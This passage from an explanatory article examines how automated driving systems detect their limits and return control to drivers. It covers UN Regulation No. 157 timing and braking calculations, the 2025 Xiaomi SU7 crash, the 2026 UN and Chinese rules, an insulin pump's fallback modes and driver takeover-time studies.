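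The regulation anticipates most of these failures. It lists roadworks, bad weather and missing lane markings as examples of events that are unknown in advance but very likely to happen. The compulsory lane-keeping test uses milder conditions. A system limited to 60 km/h must hold its lane for at least five minutes, over a range of speeds and bends, with a swerving vehicle ahead and another close alongside. Faded, erased or hidden markings appear only on a list of extra scenarios that the approval authority may add if it thinks they are justified. For any condition that the authority doesn't test, the maker must show that the system behaves safely, in an audit that relies heavily on the maker's own documents.

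### Removing the hardest traffic

UN Regulation No. 157 entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to UN treaty records. From the start, it has allowed an automated lane keeping system (ALKS) to run only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of travel. This makes the task easier because the system doesn't have to handle left turns across traffic or most of the people whose movements are hardest to predict.

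Despite the ban on pedestrians, people get out of their cars after a breakdown, and now and then someone drives the wrong way up a motorway. The UN rules therefore require an ALKS to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at walking pace (up to 5 km/h) while the car is doing 60 km/h or less. At higher speeds, it only has to take measures that reduce the chance of a collision. If another vehicle is coming towards it in its lane, it has to try to lessen the effects of a potential collision. The system may not be able to deal with these events, but the road restriction makes them rare enough for the weaker requirements to be tolerable.

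The original speed limit was 60 km/h, which in practice restricted the system to traffic jams. The maximum is now 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre (the automatic stop that follows if the driver does not respond), so that it need not stop in fast traffic. The permitted speed also depends on how far ahead the sensors can reliably detect an object.

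| Maximum speed | Required detection range | Distance to stop at 5 m/s² | Time left to start braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 27.8 m | 1.1 s |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 49.4 m | 0.5 s |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 77.2 m | 0.5 s |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 130.4 m | 0.5 s |

The first two columns come from the regulation, which bases the ranges on braking at 5 m/s², and the other two are calculated. Stopping distance is speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. At 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second), a car needs 130 metres and about seven seconds to stop, excluding any delay before braking starts. At that speed, it would cover the remaining 20 metres of detection range in just over half a second.

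A human driver would react more slowly than the system. An annex to the regulation models an attentive driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk and another 0.75 seconds before the car begins to slow. At 130 km/h, this driver would travel about 42 metres before braking and would need about 172 metres in total to stop at a deceleration of 5 m/s². Both the driver and the system can brake harder than that, so a late detection need not end in a crash. The rules class such braking by the system as an emergency manoeuvre. But the margin at high speed depends on the system reacting in about half the time an attentive driver needs.

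These figures assume a dry road and clear air. If fog cuts the detection range to 75 metres, the same rule allows only 90 km/h. On a slippery road, the regulation requires the system to lower its maximum speed to suit the available braking. With 3 m/s² of braking, a range of 150 metres and a half-second delay, the car could stop in time from a speed of up to about 103 km/h.

### Gaps, cut-ins and lane changes

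Up to 60 km/h, the UN regulation also sets the minimum distance to the vehicle ahead. The distance is the car's speed multiplied by a time gap that rises from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. At 60 km/h (16.67 metres per second), the minimum is 26.7 metres. A heavy lorry or bus needs a gap of 2.4 seconds, or 40 metres, at that speed. Above 60 km/h, each country's traffic rules apply instead.

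The regulation requires the ALKS to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can, and the values in one of the regulation's driver models suggest that a gap of 26.7 metres is enough. Suppose the front car slows at 7 m/s² and stops in 19.8 metres. The ALKS car travels 12.5 metres during a delay of 0.75 seconds and another 23.1 metres while slowing at 6 m/s². It therefore uses 15.8 metres of the gap and has almost 11 metres left, some of which it covers while its brakes build up pressure.

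The same gap leaves much less margin if the car ahead swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle. The obstacle is then about one gap and one car length away, roughly 31 metres. Stopping at 6 m/s² takes 23 metres, so the system has about half a second to start braking. A vehicle ahead makes the task easier by marking out a drivable path, but it also hides whatever is beyond it. The track tests include this manoeuvre with a car, a motorcycle and a pedestrian as the hidden obstacle.

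Another driver can also take away the gap by cutting in. For this case the regulation uses *time to collision* (TTC), the distance between the two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is shrinking. The ALKS must avoid a crash if

TTC > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the closing speed. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second the right-hand side is 0.83 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to 11.8 metres. The first part is the distance needed to lose the closing speed by braking at 6 m/s² (8.3 metres), written as a time. The 0.35 seconds leaves room for the delay before full braking.

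So if a slower car cuts in 15 metres ahead at this closing speed, the ALKS must avoid hitting it. At 10 metres the system is no longer required to succeed, but it still may not switch itself off or unreasonably change the way it is driving. The distance is measured when the other car's front tyre is 30 centimetres over the line. The requirement applies only if the other car holds a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Where the regulation gives no such figures, the system must do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". This standard is stricter than the human average used in the crash comparisons for driverless taxis.

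Lane changes bring back some of the uncertainty that the road restriction removed, because a vehicle may be approaching very fast from behind. If the sensors detect nobody in the next lane, the ALKS has to allow for a vehicle just beyond their range, travelling at 30 km/h over the limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. That vehicle should not have to brake harder than 3 m/s². A car that pulls out at 80 km/h where the limit is 130 km/h therefore needs about 113 metres of clear road behind it. On a stretch of German autobahn without a speed limit, a vehicle might approach at 220 km/h, which would require about 290 metres. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a supplement from June 2025 that confines ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of approaching vehicles.

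An ALKS must also obey the traffic law of whichever country it is in, which further narrows its domain. The approval papers list the countries for which the maker declares it has checked compliance. OICA and CLEPA's *UN R157* (2026), a proposal from the international associations of carmakers and parts suppliers, would require makers to explain how their systems identify local rules and how they tested those systems in each territory.

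### Backups for sensors, brakes and steering

A driver who is reading cannot take over the instant a steering motor fails. The UN rules normally give her at least ten seconds after a transition demand before the car begins to stop itself. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and still has to be steered. In most cars at Level 2 and below, the driver can act as the backup immediately, using the steering column and brake pedal. A Level 3 car needs its own backup, at least until she is ready.

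Engineers combine sensors that fail in different ways. A second camera helps if the first breaks, but neither works in fog, whereas radar does. Radar can't read painted lines, however, so a car with only its radar left can follow the vehicle ahead but locates its lane much less reliably. A common steering design uses an electric motor with two sets of windings, each with its own electronics and power supply. If one set fails, the other still turns the wheels, but with less force. The electric brake booster and the stability-control unit can each build up brake pressure without the other.

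Duplicate parts help most when their failures are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two steering channels fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are unrelated, both channels will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both channels, such as water in a shared connector, both will fail about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. This is why designers separate the wiring and power supplies as well as doubling the motors.

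Regulation No. 157 requires the active system to manage all situations, including failures. It can do so by switching to a separate backup system, continuing with part of the system, or removing the automated function. The approval authority must simulate a fault in at least one unit but does not test several failures at once, so the evidence on combined failures comes from the manufacturer's own analysis.

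Backup parts also don't help when a sensor works properly but misreads the scene. The regulation states that a single perception error without a failure "should not" lead to a hazardous event, although most of its clauses use "shall". The manufacturer must describe how the design prevents this and demonstrate that the design is safe. The audit must also cover situations in which the system fails to interpret its surroundings or interprets them wrongly.

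### The same steering with a driver on watch

Many cars that are not approved for Level 3 follow the same control cycle. In Europe, their lane centring can now come under Regulation No. 171, which took effect on 22 September 2024. The UN (2024) calls these systems Driver Control Assistance Systems and classes them as Level 2. They must keep a car from drifting over the lane markings in bends, up to a sideways acceleration that the maker specifies, which normally may not exceed 3 m/s². A passenger would have trouble telling such a system from an ALKS.

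The two regulations differ most in how they treat the system's limits. An ALKS must recognise every situation in which it needs to give control back, while a Level 2 system need only "aim to" detect its limits. It may have limits it cannot detect, as long as the maker documents them and satisfies the authority that this does not make the system unsafe. The driver has to watch the road throughout and is expected to handle what the system misses. If she takes her hands off the wheel or her eyes off the road for more than a few seconds, the system has to prompt her.

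The less capable system is therefore allowed on more kinds of road, because it relies on a person to deal with the added uncertainty. Regulation No. 171 does not restrict lane centring to divided roads or to roads without pedestrians, and it permits the function even where there are no lane markings if the system has another reliable way to find its path.

The driver must also be able to override Level 2 steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, about what it takes to hold up a five-kilogram weight. Sideways acceleration may increase by no more than 5 m/s² per second, averaged over half a second, so it takes about 0.6 seconds to reach the normal limit of 3 m/s². This gives an attentive driver time to feel an error before it becomes large, but it helps much less if the driver is daydreaming with her hands on the wheel. The regulation's introduction acknowledges that drivers are likely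 to supervise a system less as it gets better.

Regulators have since been moving the two categories closer together. The original Regulation No. 171 left its sections on hands-off driving blank. According to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, a UN working party endorsed new rules in January 2026 that would let Level 2 cars begin manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel on motorways but would have to keep them on it elsewhere, including in cities. The working party sent the draft on for a vote in June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative had objected that the changes might bring these systems too close to automated driving. The objection has some merit, since such a car would do nearly everything an ALKS does, and more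 on city streets, while still depending on the driver to catch its errors.

### How narrow the first products were

Honda offered the first Level 3 car. Japan's transport ministry approved its Traffic Jam Pilot in November 2020, and Honda leased 100 Legend saloons equipped with it from March 2021. The system worked only in congestion on expressways. It could start below about 30 km/h and had to disengage above about 50 km/h, and this gap kept it from switching on and off each time the queue sped up a little. It also needed a detailed map, a satellite position and weather in which its sensors could detect the surroundings.

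Mercedes-Benz won approval for Drive Pilot in Germany in December 2021, under Regulation No. 157. At first it drove at up to 60 km/h in dense motorway traffic, but not in tunnels, roadworks or heavy rain. A later version reached 95 km/h, but only in the right-hand lane and behind another vehicle. The vehicle in front has just driven over the same road, which compensates for some of what the sensors may miss at a distance. Keeping to the right also leaves fewer lanes to cross to reach the hard shoulder.

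BMW's Personal Pilot L3 followed in the 7 Series in Germany in 2024. It too was limited to 60 km/h and to motorways with separate carriageways, though BMW said it also worked in the dark.

The regulation had allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h since January 2023, but all of these systems, some of which have since been withdrawn by their makers, were limited to much lower speeds. These cautious limits made the driving easier for the systems, but also meant that ordinary journeys went outside the permitted conditions more often. A system that works only up to 60 km/h has to return control whenever a traffic jam clears, and one that needs a vehicle ahead may have to do so when that vehicle takes the next exit.

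## How a system detects its limits and asks for a takeover

A car that must return control when a traffic jam clears can detect the change from its own speed. Most other limits are harder to identify, and engineers combine several methods because each detects a different kind of limit.

### Maps, self-checks and disagreements

Limits tied to a place are the easiest to detect. The car's stored map marks the stretches of motorway where the system may run, and the car finds its position on that map from satellite signals, wheel speeds and landmarks. If the permitted stretch ends in 5 kilometres, a car at 130 km/h has more than two minutes' notice. A position error of 10 metres along the road changes that notice by less than a third of a second. A sideways error of the same size matters more, because a service road may run right beside the motorway and the car could confuse the two.

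Weather has no fixed boundary, but the car can infer rain from the wipers' sensor, ice from the air temperature and fog from laser reflections close to the bumper. Measuring how well the sensors are working is often more useful. If they usually detect other vehicles at 200 metres and today detect them at 90, the detection range has shrunk, whatever the cause. The UN rules require the system to check continuously for failures and for loss of range. For example, they suggest confirming after each start that the system has detected at least one object at or beyond its declared range. A car on an empty road at night might therefore have to wait for other traffic before automated driving becomes available. When the range shrinks, the system can slow the car, hand back control or stay off.

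Self-checks find sensors that are dirty, blinded or broken, but a clean camera that has locked on to the wrong line will pass them. To catch this kind of error, the software can compare the bend in the painted line with the bend on the map, or the lane's position with the path of the vehicles ahead. It can also compare each new measurement with its own prediction. In the earlier Kalman filter example, the software predicted that the car would be 21 centimetres from the lane's centre, and the camera measured 27. If such differences typically vary by about 5 centimetres, a gap of 6 is ordinary. If the camera jumps to an old line and measures 60, the gap is nearly eight times the typical variation, and the software can reject the measurement.

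A gradual error can stay below that threshold. Suppose the old line peels away from the true lane by 1 centimetre per frame, at 20 frames a second. The filter gives each measurement a third of the weight, so its estimate follows the false line, and the gap between prediction and measurement settles at about 3 centimetres, which looks like noise. The car, with 92 centimetres to spare on each side, would reach the true lane marking in under five seconds without any frame exceeding the threshold. A comparison with the map or with the lorry ahead might still catch the error, provided the map is current and the lorry has not followed the same old line.

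### Detectors for unfamiliar scenes

All these checks cover only signs of trouble that an engineer anticipated. Researchers have tried to catch the rest with *out-of-distribution detection*, in which a learned detector estimates whether a scene resembles the driving software's training data.

The simplest detector raises an alarm when the image-recognition network's confidence is low. This works poorly because a network trained to distinguish cars, lorries and pedestrians may confidently label a sofa as one of them. Other detectors measure how much the network's internal response to an image differs from its responses to the training images, or run several networks and check whether they disagree. Developers can also train the network on unrelated objects so that it learns to assign them low confidence.

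Every detector has a threshold, and lowering it to catch more unfamiliar objects also produces more false alarms. Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector misses 5% of the unfamiliar pixels, then measure the share of ordinary pixels it flags by mistake. SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark that Robin Chan and colleagues published in 2021, did this with photographs of unusual animals, vehicles and objects on and near roads. A detector based on raw confidence flagged 72% of the ordinary pixels, while one trained to give low confidence on unrelated images flagged 15%. Later detectors reduced the figure on the same benchmark to a few per cent, but a rate per pixel does not translate directly into missed obstacles or needless takeovers per journey.

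More recent work suggests that some of the tests were faulty. *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined a family of fast object detectors and the filters meant to stop them from labelling unfamiliar objects as familiar ones. The test images were supposed to contain no familiar objects, but around 13% of the objects the detector picked out were familiar. When a filter accepted a correct label for one of these, the test counted it as an error. The researchers then retrained a detector on artificial examples of unfamiliar objects that resembled familiar ones. The retrained detector and a filter together cut false labels on a set of driving images by 88%. This is a relative reduction, so the number of dangerous errors that remain depends on how many there were to begin with.

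Even a very low false-alarm rate can be too high for a car. Suppose a detector makes one judgement a second, raises a false alarm on one ordinary scene in a thousand and misses 5% of the dangerous ones. It will interrupt the driver about every 17 minutes. If the driving software dangerously misreads a scene once every 10,000 kilometres, at an average of 100 km/h, there will be about 360 false alarms for each real error. Designers can require three alarms in a row before the system reacts, but this delays the reaction by two seconds, during which the car travels 56 metres. It also removes fewer false alarms than they might hope, because an odd shadow or an unusual trailer tends to stay in view for all three judgements.

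### Why an unnoticed error brings no request

The software issues a transition demand only when one of its checks finds a problem. If it makes a mistake that every check misses, it issues no demand, and the display still shows the driver that all is well because it takes its information from the same software.

In the example above, the detector misses 5% of dangerous misreadings, or one every 200,000 kilometres. Most people drive less than that in ten years, but 10,000 cars that each cover 10,000 kilometres a year on the system would have 500 such errors a year between them, all without a takeover request beforehand. Many would do no harm, because the lane might straighten or the automatic emergency brake might activate.

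Adding a second monitor helps less if it fails on the same scenes as the first. Two detectors that use the same camera image may both accept the same old lane marking, just as two steering motors fail together when water gets into a connector they share. A monitor that uses different evidence, such as radar reflections from the crash barrier, is more likely to disagree with the first.

The duty in Regulation No. 157 to recognise all situations that need a handback is therefore demanding, and an approval authority can only partly check compliance. The manufacturer has to list the types of situation in which its system will ask for a takeover. The authority can test the items on the list and question the manufacturer about what is missing, but the list cannot include situations that nobody has thought of.

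### From the demand to a standstill

The regulation separates *planned events*, which are known in advance, such as the exit where the route leaves the motorway, from *unplanned events*, such as a load falling from a lorry or an ambulance coming up from behind, which are likely to happen on some journey but at no known time. For an unplanned event or a failure, the system must demand that the driver take over as soon as it detects the problem. For a planned event, it must do so early enough for the car to stop before reaching the event if the driver never responds.

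The takeover demand starts with a visual signal, including a picture of hands on a steering wheel, and either a sound or something the driver can feel. Any film or game on the car's own screens stops at once, but the rule does not cover a phone the driver is holding. The system keeps driving during this phase. It may slow down, but normally may not stop unless traffic or an obstacle requires it.

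Within four seconds of the takeover demand, the warning has to become stronger and include a signal the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the system starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began. The car then switches on its hazard lights and slows, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s², though it may briefly brake harder to rouse the driver.

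The table follows a car that holds 130 km/h until the manoeuvre begins and then brakes steadily at 4 m/s².

| Time since the demand | Distance covered | Speed | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 130 km/h | The demand begins |
| 4 s | 144 m | 130 km/h | Latest moment for the stronger warning |
| 10 s | 361 m | 130 km/h | Earliest normal start of the minimum risk manoeuvre |
| 13 s | 451 m | 87 km/h | Usual earliest start of a lane change towards a safer place |
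| 19 s | 524 m | 0 km/h | Standstill |

After the first 361 metres, stopping takes another 163 metres (36.1² ÷ 8), so the system must issue the demand at least 524 metres before a planned exit. At 60 km/h, the same calculation gives 201 metres.

Real cars may need more or less room. If the system slows the car at 1 m/s² during the ten seconds, the car will be travelling at 94 km/h when the manoeuvre starts and will stop 396 metres after the demand. If the system holds its speed and then brakes at a gentler 2 m/s², as it may have to while crossing a busy lane, the car needs 687 metres. The regulation sets no latest start for the manoeuvre, so a manufacturer can give the driver more than ten seconds, provided the system issues the demand for a planned event correspondingly earlier.

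A map can easily provide 524 metres' notice, but the sensors usually can't. The forward detection range required at 130 km/h is 150 metres, which the car covers in just over four seconds. If a load falls on to the road at that distance, the system has to issue a takeover demand and avoid the load itself, because the car will reach it well before the driver's ten seconds are up. The ten-second rule therefore gives the driver time to take over a car that can still drive, but doesn't guarantee ten seconds' warning of a hazard.

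Lost lane markings are an intermediate case. The road ahead may be clear, but the car has to steer for at least ten seconds without the paint it normally follows. At motorway speed, dead reckoning from the last good measurement may work for only three or four seconds, so the car needs another guide, such as the crash barrier, the vehicle ahead or the map. During the stop, the regulation allows a car without visible markings to follow a suitable path based on the traffic and the road's structure.

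If a severe failure affects the power supply, the brakes or an essential control unit, the system may start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately and brake harder. It may no longer be able to meet its other requirements at this point, and the regulation allows for this. The system must still aim to hand control safely to the driver, and the manufacturer must declare in advance which failures it will treat this way.

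The car should stop in the least risky place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder, an emergency bay, the slowest lane or the lane it is already in. A system approved only up to 60 km/h need not be able to change lanes, so it may stop the car in a traffic lane with its hazard lights flashing. The system then switches itself off, leaves the hazard lights on and keeps the car stationary until somebody drives it. The driver cannot reactivate the system until she has restarted the car. The stopped car is in a *safe state* only in a limited sense, because its safety still depends on other drivers noticing it.

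### Checking that someone is ready

Ten seconds to take over are of little use if the driver is asleep or in the back seat, so the system has to keep checking that she is available. It will not start unless she is belted in and available. If she leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles, it issues a transition demand.

The car also has to monitor signs that the driver is awake and available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it has not detected at least two of these signs in the last 30 seconds, it warns the driver. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a transition demand.

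These intervals can add up to more than a minute. Imagine that a driver loses consciousness at 130 km/h just after the system has registered both signs. The system may take 30 seconds to class her as unavailable, another 15 to issue the demand, 10 more to begin the minimum risk manoeuvre and 9 to stop the car. In those 64 seconds, the car would travel a little over 2 kilometres. It would still be steering and braking normally, so the delay is far less dangerous than in a car the driver has to steer. Shorter limits would also cause more false alarms for drivers who are sitting still and reading.

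An available driver is one who could take over. Before the system hands over control in response to a takeover demand, it also needs signs that she is doing so. If she takes hold of the wheel, the system may switch itself off only after confirming that she is attentive. The regulation counts her as attentive if she is looking mainly at the road, if she looks at the mirrors, or if her head movements are directed mainly at driving. She can also take control by steering firmly, by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel, or by pressing the off switch. If she uses the switch, the car must make sure that she has control of the steering.

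If the driver presses the brake pedal without touching the wheel, the car slows as she wants, but the system keeps steering and issues a transition demand. This prevents a partial takeover in which the driver controls the pedals but nobody is steering. The system may also weaken or block an input that would cause an imminent collision, such as a startled swerve into the next lane.

None of these checks can measure whether the driver understands the traffic around her, and drivers commonly look at the road and take the wheel before they do. The UN rules allow for this in a few small ways. The system must turn on the wipers, lights and demister when the driver will need them to resume control. After it switches off, it may reduce its steering support gradually. It must not switch automatically to a Level 2 mode that keeps the car in its lane, because a driver who felt the car still steering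 might think she was not yet in charge.

The car must also record each transition demand, the reason for it and how the system was switched off, which helps investigators establish who was driving. The time stamps need only be accurate to within a second. The car doesn't log errors it fails to detect, so the record may contain nothing unusual until the driver intervenes or the car detects a collision.

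### The Xiaomi crash

A crash in China shows how little time a late warning can leave. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling on a motorway in Anhui province with navigation-assisted driving on, a Level 2 system that left the driver responsible for watching the road. Roadworks had closed the carriageway ahead, and barriers directed traffic onto the other side. The car hit a concrete barrier, and three university students died.

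Xiaomi published an outline of the vehicle's log three days later. The assistance had been on for 17 minutes, at 116 km/h. Nearly eight minutes before the crash, the car had told the driver to hold the steering wheel. The rest happened within four seconds or so:

| Time | Entry in the log |
|---|---|
| 22:44:24 | The system warns of an obstacle and begins to slow the car |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steers left and presses the brake to 31% |
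| 22:44:26 | The driver steers slightly right and presses the brake to 38% |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier |

The last speed Xiaomi could confirm before the impact was about 97 km/h. The driver responded quickly, about a second after the warning, but had only one to three seconds of control. At the original speed, a car needs 130 metres to stop at 4 m/s² and about 74 metres even at 7 m/s², and it covers 64 metres in two seconds. If the collision came near the start of the recorded interval, the driver could hardly have stopped in time. If it came near the end, very hard braking from the moment of the warning might have been enough on a dry road, but the driver would have had to judge a barrier in the dark immediately and correctly.

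The timetable in Regulation No. 157 is a useful comparison, although the regulation did not apply to this car. A car that travels at 116 km/h for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² covers 452 metres before it stops. The crash was over by about the time an ALKS would have had to strengthen its first warning.

An ALKS might not have detected the barrier any sooner. At that speed, the regulation requires a detection range of about 122 metres, which the car would cover in just under four seconds. But an ALKS must be able to stop by itself for a blocked lane. Braking at 5 m/s², it would need 104 metres to stop, so it would have about half a second to start braking. The Xiaomi system could warn and slow down, but it was designed to rely on the driver to deal with the barrier. Xiaomi said that the automatic emergency brake on this version of the car did not respond to obstacles such as traffic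 cones and water-filled barriers.

The log shows that a driver can take over promptly and still be too late. It comes from the manufacturer, gives times only to the second, and leaves unclear what the driver saw before the warning and whether the car would have stopped if she had left the controls alone.

### The rules adopted in 2026

Regulation No. 157 covers one motorway function, but on 24 June 2026 the UN forum that writes vehicle rules adopted a much broader framework for automated driving systems. According to an AFP report in The Korea Herald, the forum held two votes on identical sets of rules because its members belong to two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

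Reports differed on when the rules would take effect. Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a reprint of a UN News article, gave the date as roughly a month after the vote. The secretary of the working party behind the rules told AFP that he expected January 2027. Under the 1958 agreement, the rules cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. United Nations (2026), the treaty notice, informed governments of draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July 2026, and the treaty's members have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do (at least 13 of 62), the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day.

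The new regulation is less prescriptive than No. 157. In a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict pass/fail tests. A manufacturer has to argue, with evidence, that its handbacks are safe. This suits a framework that covers both private cars with drivers and taxis without them, but it makes the result depend more on how well the authority examines the argument.

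The working papers that GlobalAutoRegs summarises include some of the handback requirements. They distinguish features that may pass control to a "fallback user" from other features. Under the draft guidance, the user must continuously receive enough information to take over, for example through ambient lighting or changes in the dashboard's colour, so that she is not unprepared when the system asks her to do so. One criterion for her readiness is that she is looking at the area relevant to the driving task. The guidance divides this area into the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments, and whether looking at just one of them is enough depends on the feature and the situation. Regulation No. 157 accepts looking at the mirrors alone.

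If nobody takes over, the system must fall back to a "mitigated risk condition", the new rules' counterpart to the state in which a minimum risk manoeuvre ends. An amendment described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) has manufacturers explain how each feature responds to failures, by switching to a backup, continuing with reduced functions or removing the automated function. The guidance also recommends testing with the range of people reasonably expected to use the system, not just engineers.

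The working group left some difficult topics for later, including how a system is switched off and how control passes from automated driving to driver assistance. That transition matters because many cars will have both a Level 3 and a Level 2 mode, and a driver who mistakes one for the other may not be watching when she should be. In April 2026 the group's experts also recommended omitting a piece of draft guidance, because the group had not fully explored how fallback differs between the types of feature.

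China has followed with a compulsory national standard, GB 44721-2026. *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026) reports that the industry ministry published it on 4 August 2026 and plans to apply it from 1 July 2027. The standard covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems in passenger and goods vehicles, except automated parking. A system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver. It must switch on and off safely, show clearly whether it is ready, active or switched off, and carry out a minimum-risk strategy under specified conditions. Level 3 systems must also monitor whether the driver is able to take over. Manufacturers must explain the system's limits and when the user's role changes.

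The standard is closely related to the UN framework but goes further in places. According to 北京日报's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026), China's industry ministry said in June that its draft set more detailed requirements for each of the two levels, gave more attention to user training and added a uniform set of test scenarios. Common scenarios make it easier to compare how different manufacturers' systems hand back control, although manufacturers can also design their systems around a fixed set.

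Neither set of rules would have covered the Xiaomi system, because both leave out Level 2 assistance. Level 2 systems are not required to recognise all their limits, so a more reliable Level 3 handback would not help their drivers.

### An insulin pump that returns control

Some medical devices hand control back to people on a very different time scale. People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin, and too much or too little can be dangerous. A *hybrid closed-loop* pump reads a glucose sensor under the skin every few minutes and automatically adjusts the background flow of insulin. It is called "hybrid" because the user still has to tell the pump about meals and confirm the doses for them.

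Medtronic's MiniMed 670G insulin pump, which US regulators approved in 2016 as the first such system, checks its limits in similar ways to an automated car. If it loses the sensor's signal or detects that the readings may be wrong, it stops adjusting the dose and delivers insulin at a fixed, cautious rate for up to 90 minutes. The user can usually resolve the problem by pricking a finger and entering a blood reading. If the problem remains after 90 minutes, the pump switches to manual mode and delivers the background rates that the user and doctor programmed earlier. It also switches when glucose has stayed very high for too long, since this suggests that the automation isn't controlling glucose properly or that insulin is not reaching the body.

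The pump can wait 90 minutes for a person to take over, compared with ten seconds for a car, because glucose changes slowly and most people can tolerate a preset flow of insulin for a while. Missing the alarm overnight seldom causes immediate harm. Based on the time available, this should be one of the easier handbacks to design.

Users nevertheless found it a burden. Laurel Messer and colleagues (2018) studied 31 adolescents and young adults during the trial that led to the pump's approval. The share of time in automatic mode fell from 87% at the start to 72% after three months. High glucose and alerts about the sensor or insulin delivery caused most of the exits. Cari Berget and colleagues (2020) followed 92 young people using the pump in ordinary clinical care. Their time in automatic mode fell from 66% in the first month to 51% in the sixth, by which point 30% had stopped using the mode.

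Rayhan Lal and colleagues (2019) found a similar rate in a group of 79 patients aged 9 to 61. After a year, 26 (33%) had stopped using automatic mode. Sixteen of them gave sensor problems as the reason, while 3 mentioned a fear of low glucose. These were small groups, and the figures for time outside automatic mode combine forced exits with periods when users chose to leave it off. Still, the reasons people gave suggest that they stopped more because of the work of keeping the automation running than because they distrusted its dosing.

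The pump mostly left automatic mode because its safety checks were working as designed. But a check that interrupts people too often can lead them to give up the automation and lose benefits such as more time with glucose in the healthy range. Medtronic designed the successor, the 780G, to leave automatic mode less often. Julien Da Silva and colleagues (2022) reported that 4,120 users of the 780G spent 94% of the time in automatic mode. Those users had chosen to upload their data, and company employees took part in the analysis, so the figure may overstate the pump's performance. Even so, the difference from the earlier model is large enough to suggest that many of its exits were avoidable.

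## How long a person needs to regain control

A driver usually has only seconds to take over, and whether they are enough depends on what she has to do in them.

### From the signal to steady steering

The driver approaching the roadworks is reading when the transition demand begins. First she has to notice it, which is easier if the car sounds a chime than if a symbol lights up. She looks up, puts down whatever she is holding, grasps the wheel and moves a foot to the pedals. She has to work out what the cones mean, who is beside her and who is coming up behind. Then she decides whether to brake, change lane or follow the cones, and acts. She still needs time to steady the car after that, because her first corrections may be too large or too small.

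The steps in regaining control overlap. A driver can take hold of the wheel while she is still searching the road, and she may brake to gain time before she has chosen a lane.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, found that researchers also stop measuring take-over time at different points. Some stop when the driver's hands touch the wheel. Others stop at the first deliberate input, usually defined as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. The second measure includes the time taken to decide what to do, but not the time taken to steady the vehicle. It can also make a bad takeover look good, because a startled 3-degree jerk of the wheel would count as deliberate input.

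### Hands return before understanding

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator of a three-lane motorway. The car drove itself at 120 km/h. The researchers told the drivers that the system was flawless and gave them a visual search task, which half did on a handheld tablet and half on a screen in the centre console. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved, revealing a crash in the lane, and the car signalled the driver to take over. Some drivers had 5 seconds before reaching the crash and the others had 7. The middle lane was free, so a careful driver could check the mirror and the blind spot and then change lane.

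Gold and Klaus Bengler reported in 2014 that, with the same two time budgets, drivers first looked at the road after 0.7 and 0.9 seconds and touched the wheel after 1.5 and 1.8 seconds. In the 2013 experiment, drivers made their first deliberate input after about 2.1 and 2.9 seconds. Drivers therefore acted about one and a half to two seconds after first looking at the road.

Only a minority of the drivers who changed lane looked over their shoulder, which suggests that they acted on incomplete information about the traffic around them. Gold and colleagues concluded that a vehicle in the blind spot could have caused accidents in both groups. Three drivers with the 5-second time budget stopped needlessly or swerved on to the hard shoulder.

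Drivers seem to reach for the wheel almost by reflex. Two of the studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed found that the time drivers needed to get their hands and feet ready hardly changed from one situation to another, so most of the variation in how long they take to regain control must come from understanding the situation and choosing a response. Jarosch, Gold and colleagues describe an experiment by Kathrin Zeeb that is consistent with this in *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*. Drivers who had been watching a video or reading the news on a central screen looked up, took the wheel and switched off the automation about as quickly as drivers with nothing to do, but they steered less well afterwards.

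*Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) measured how long 37 experienced drivers took to steady the car after automation switched off in a motorway simulator at Leeds. In one drive, the automation switched off for a minute after every six minutes. In another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. In both drives, people took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane, during which they travelled more than a kilometre.

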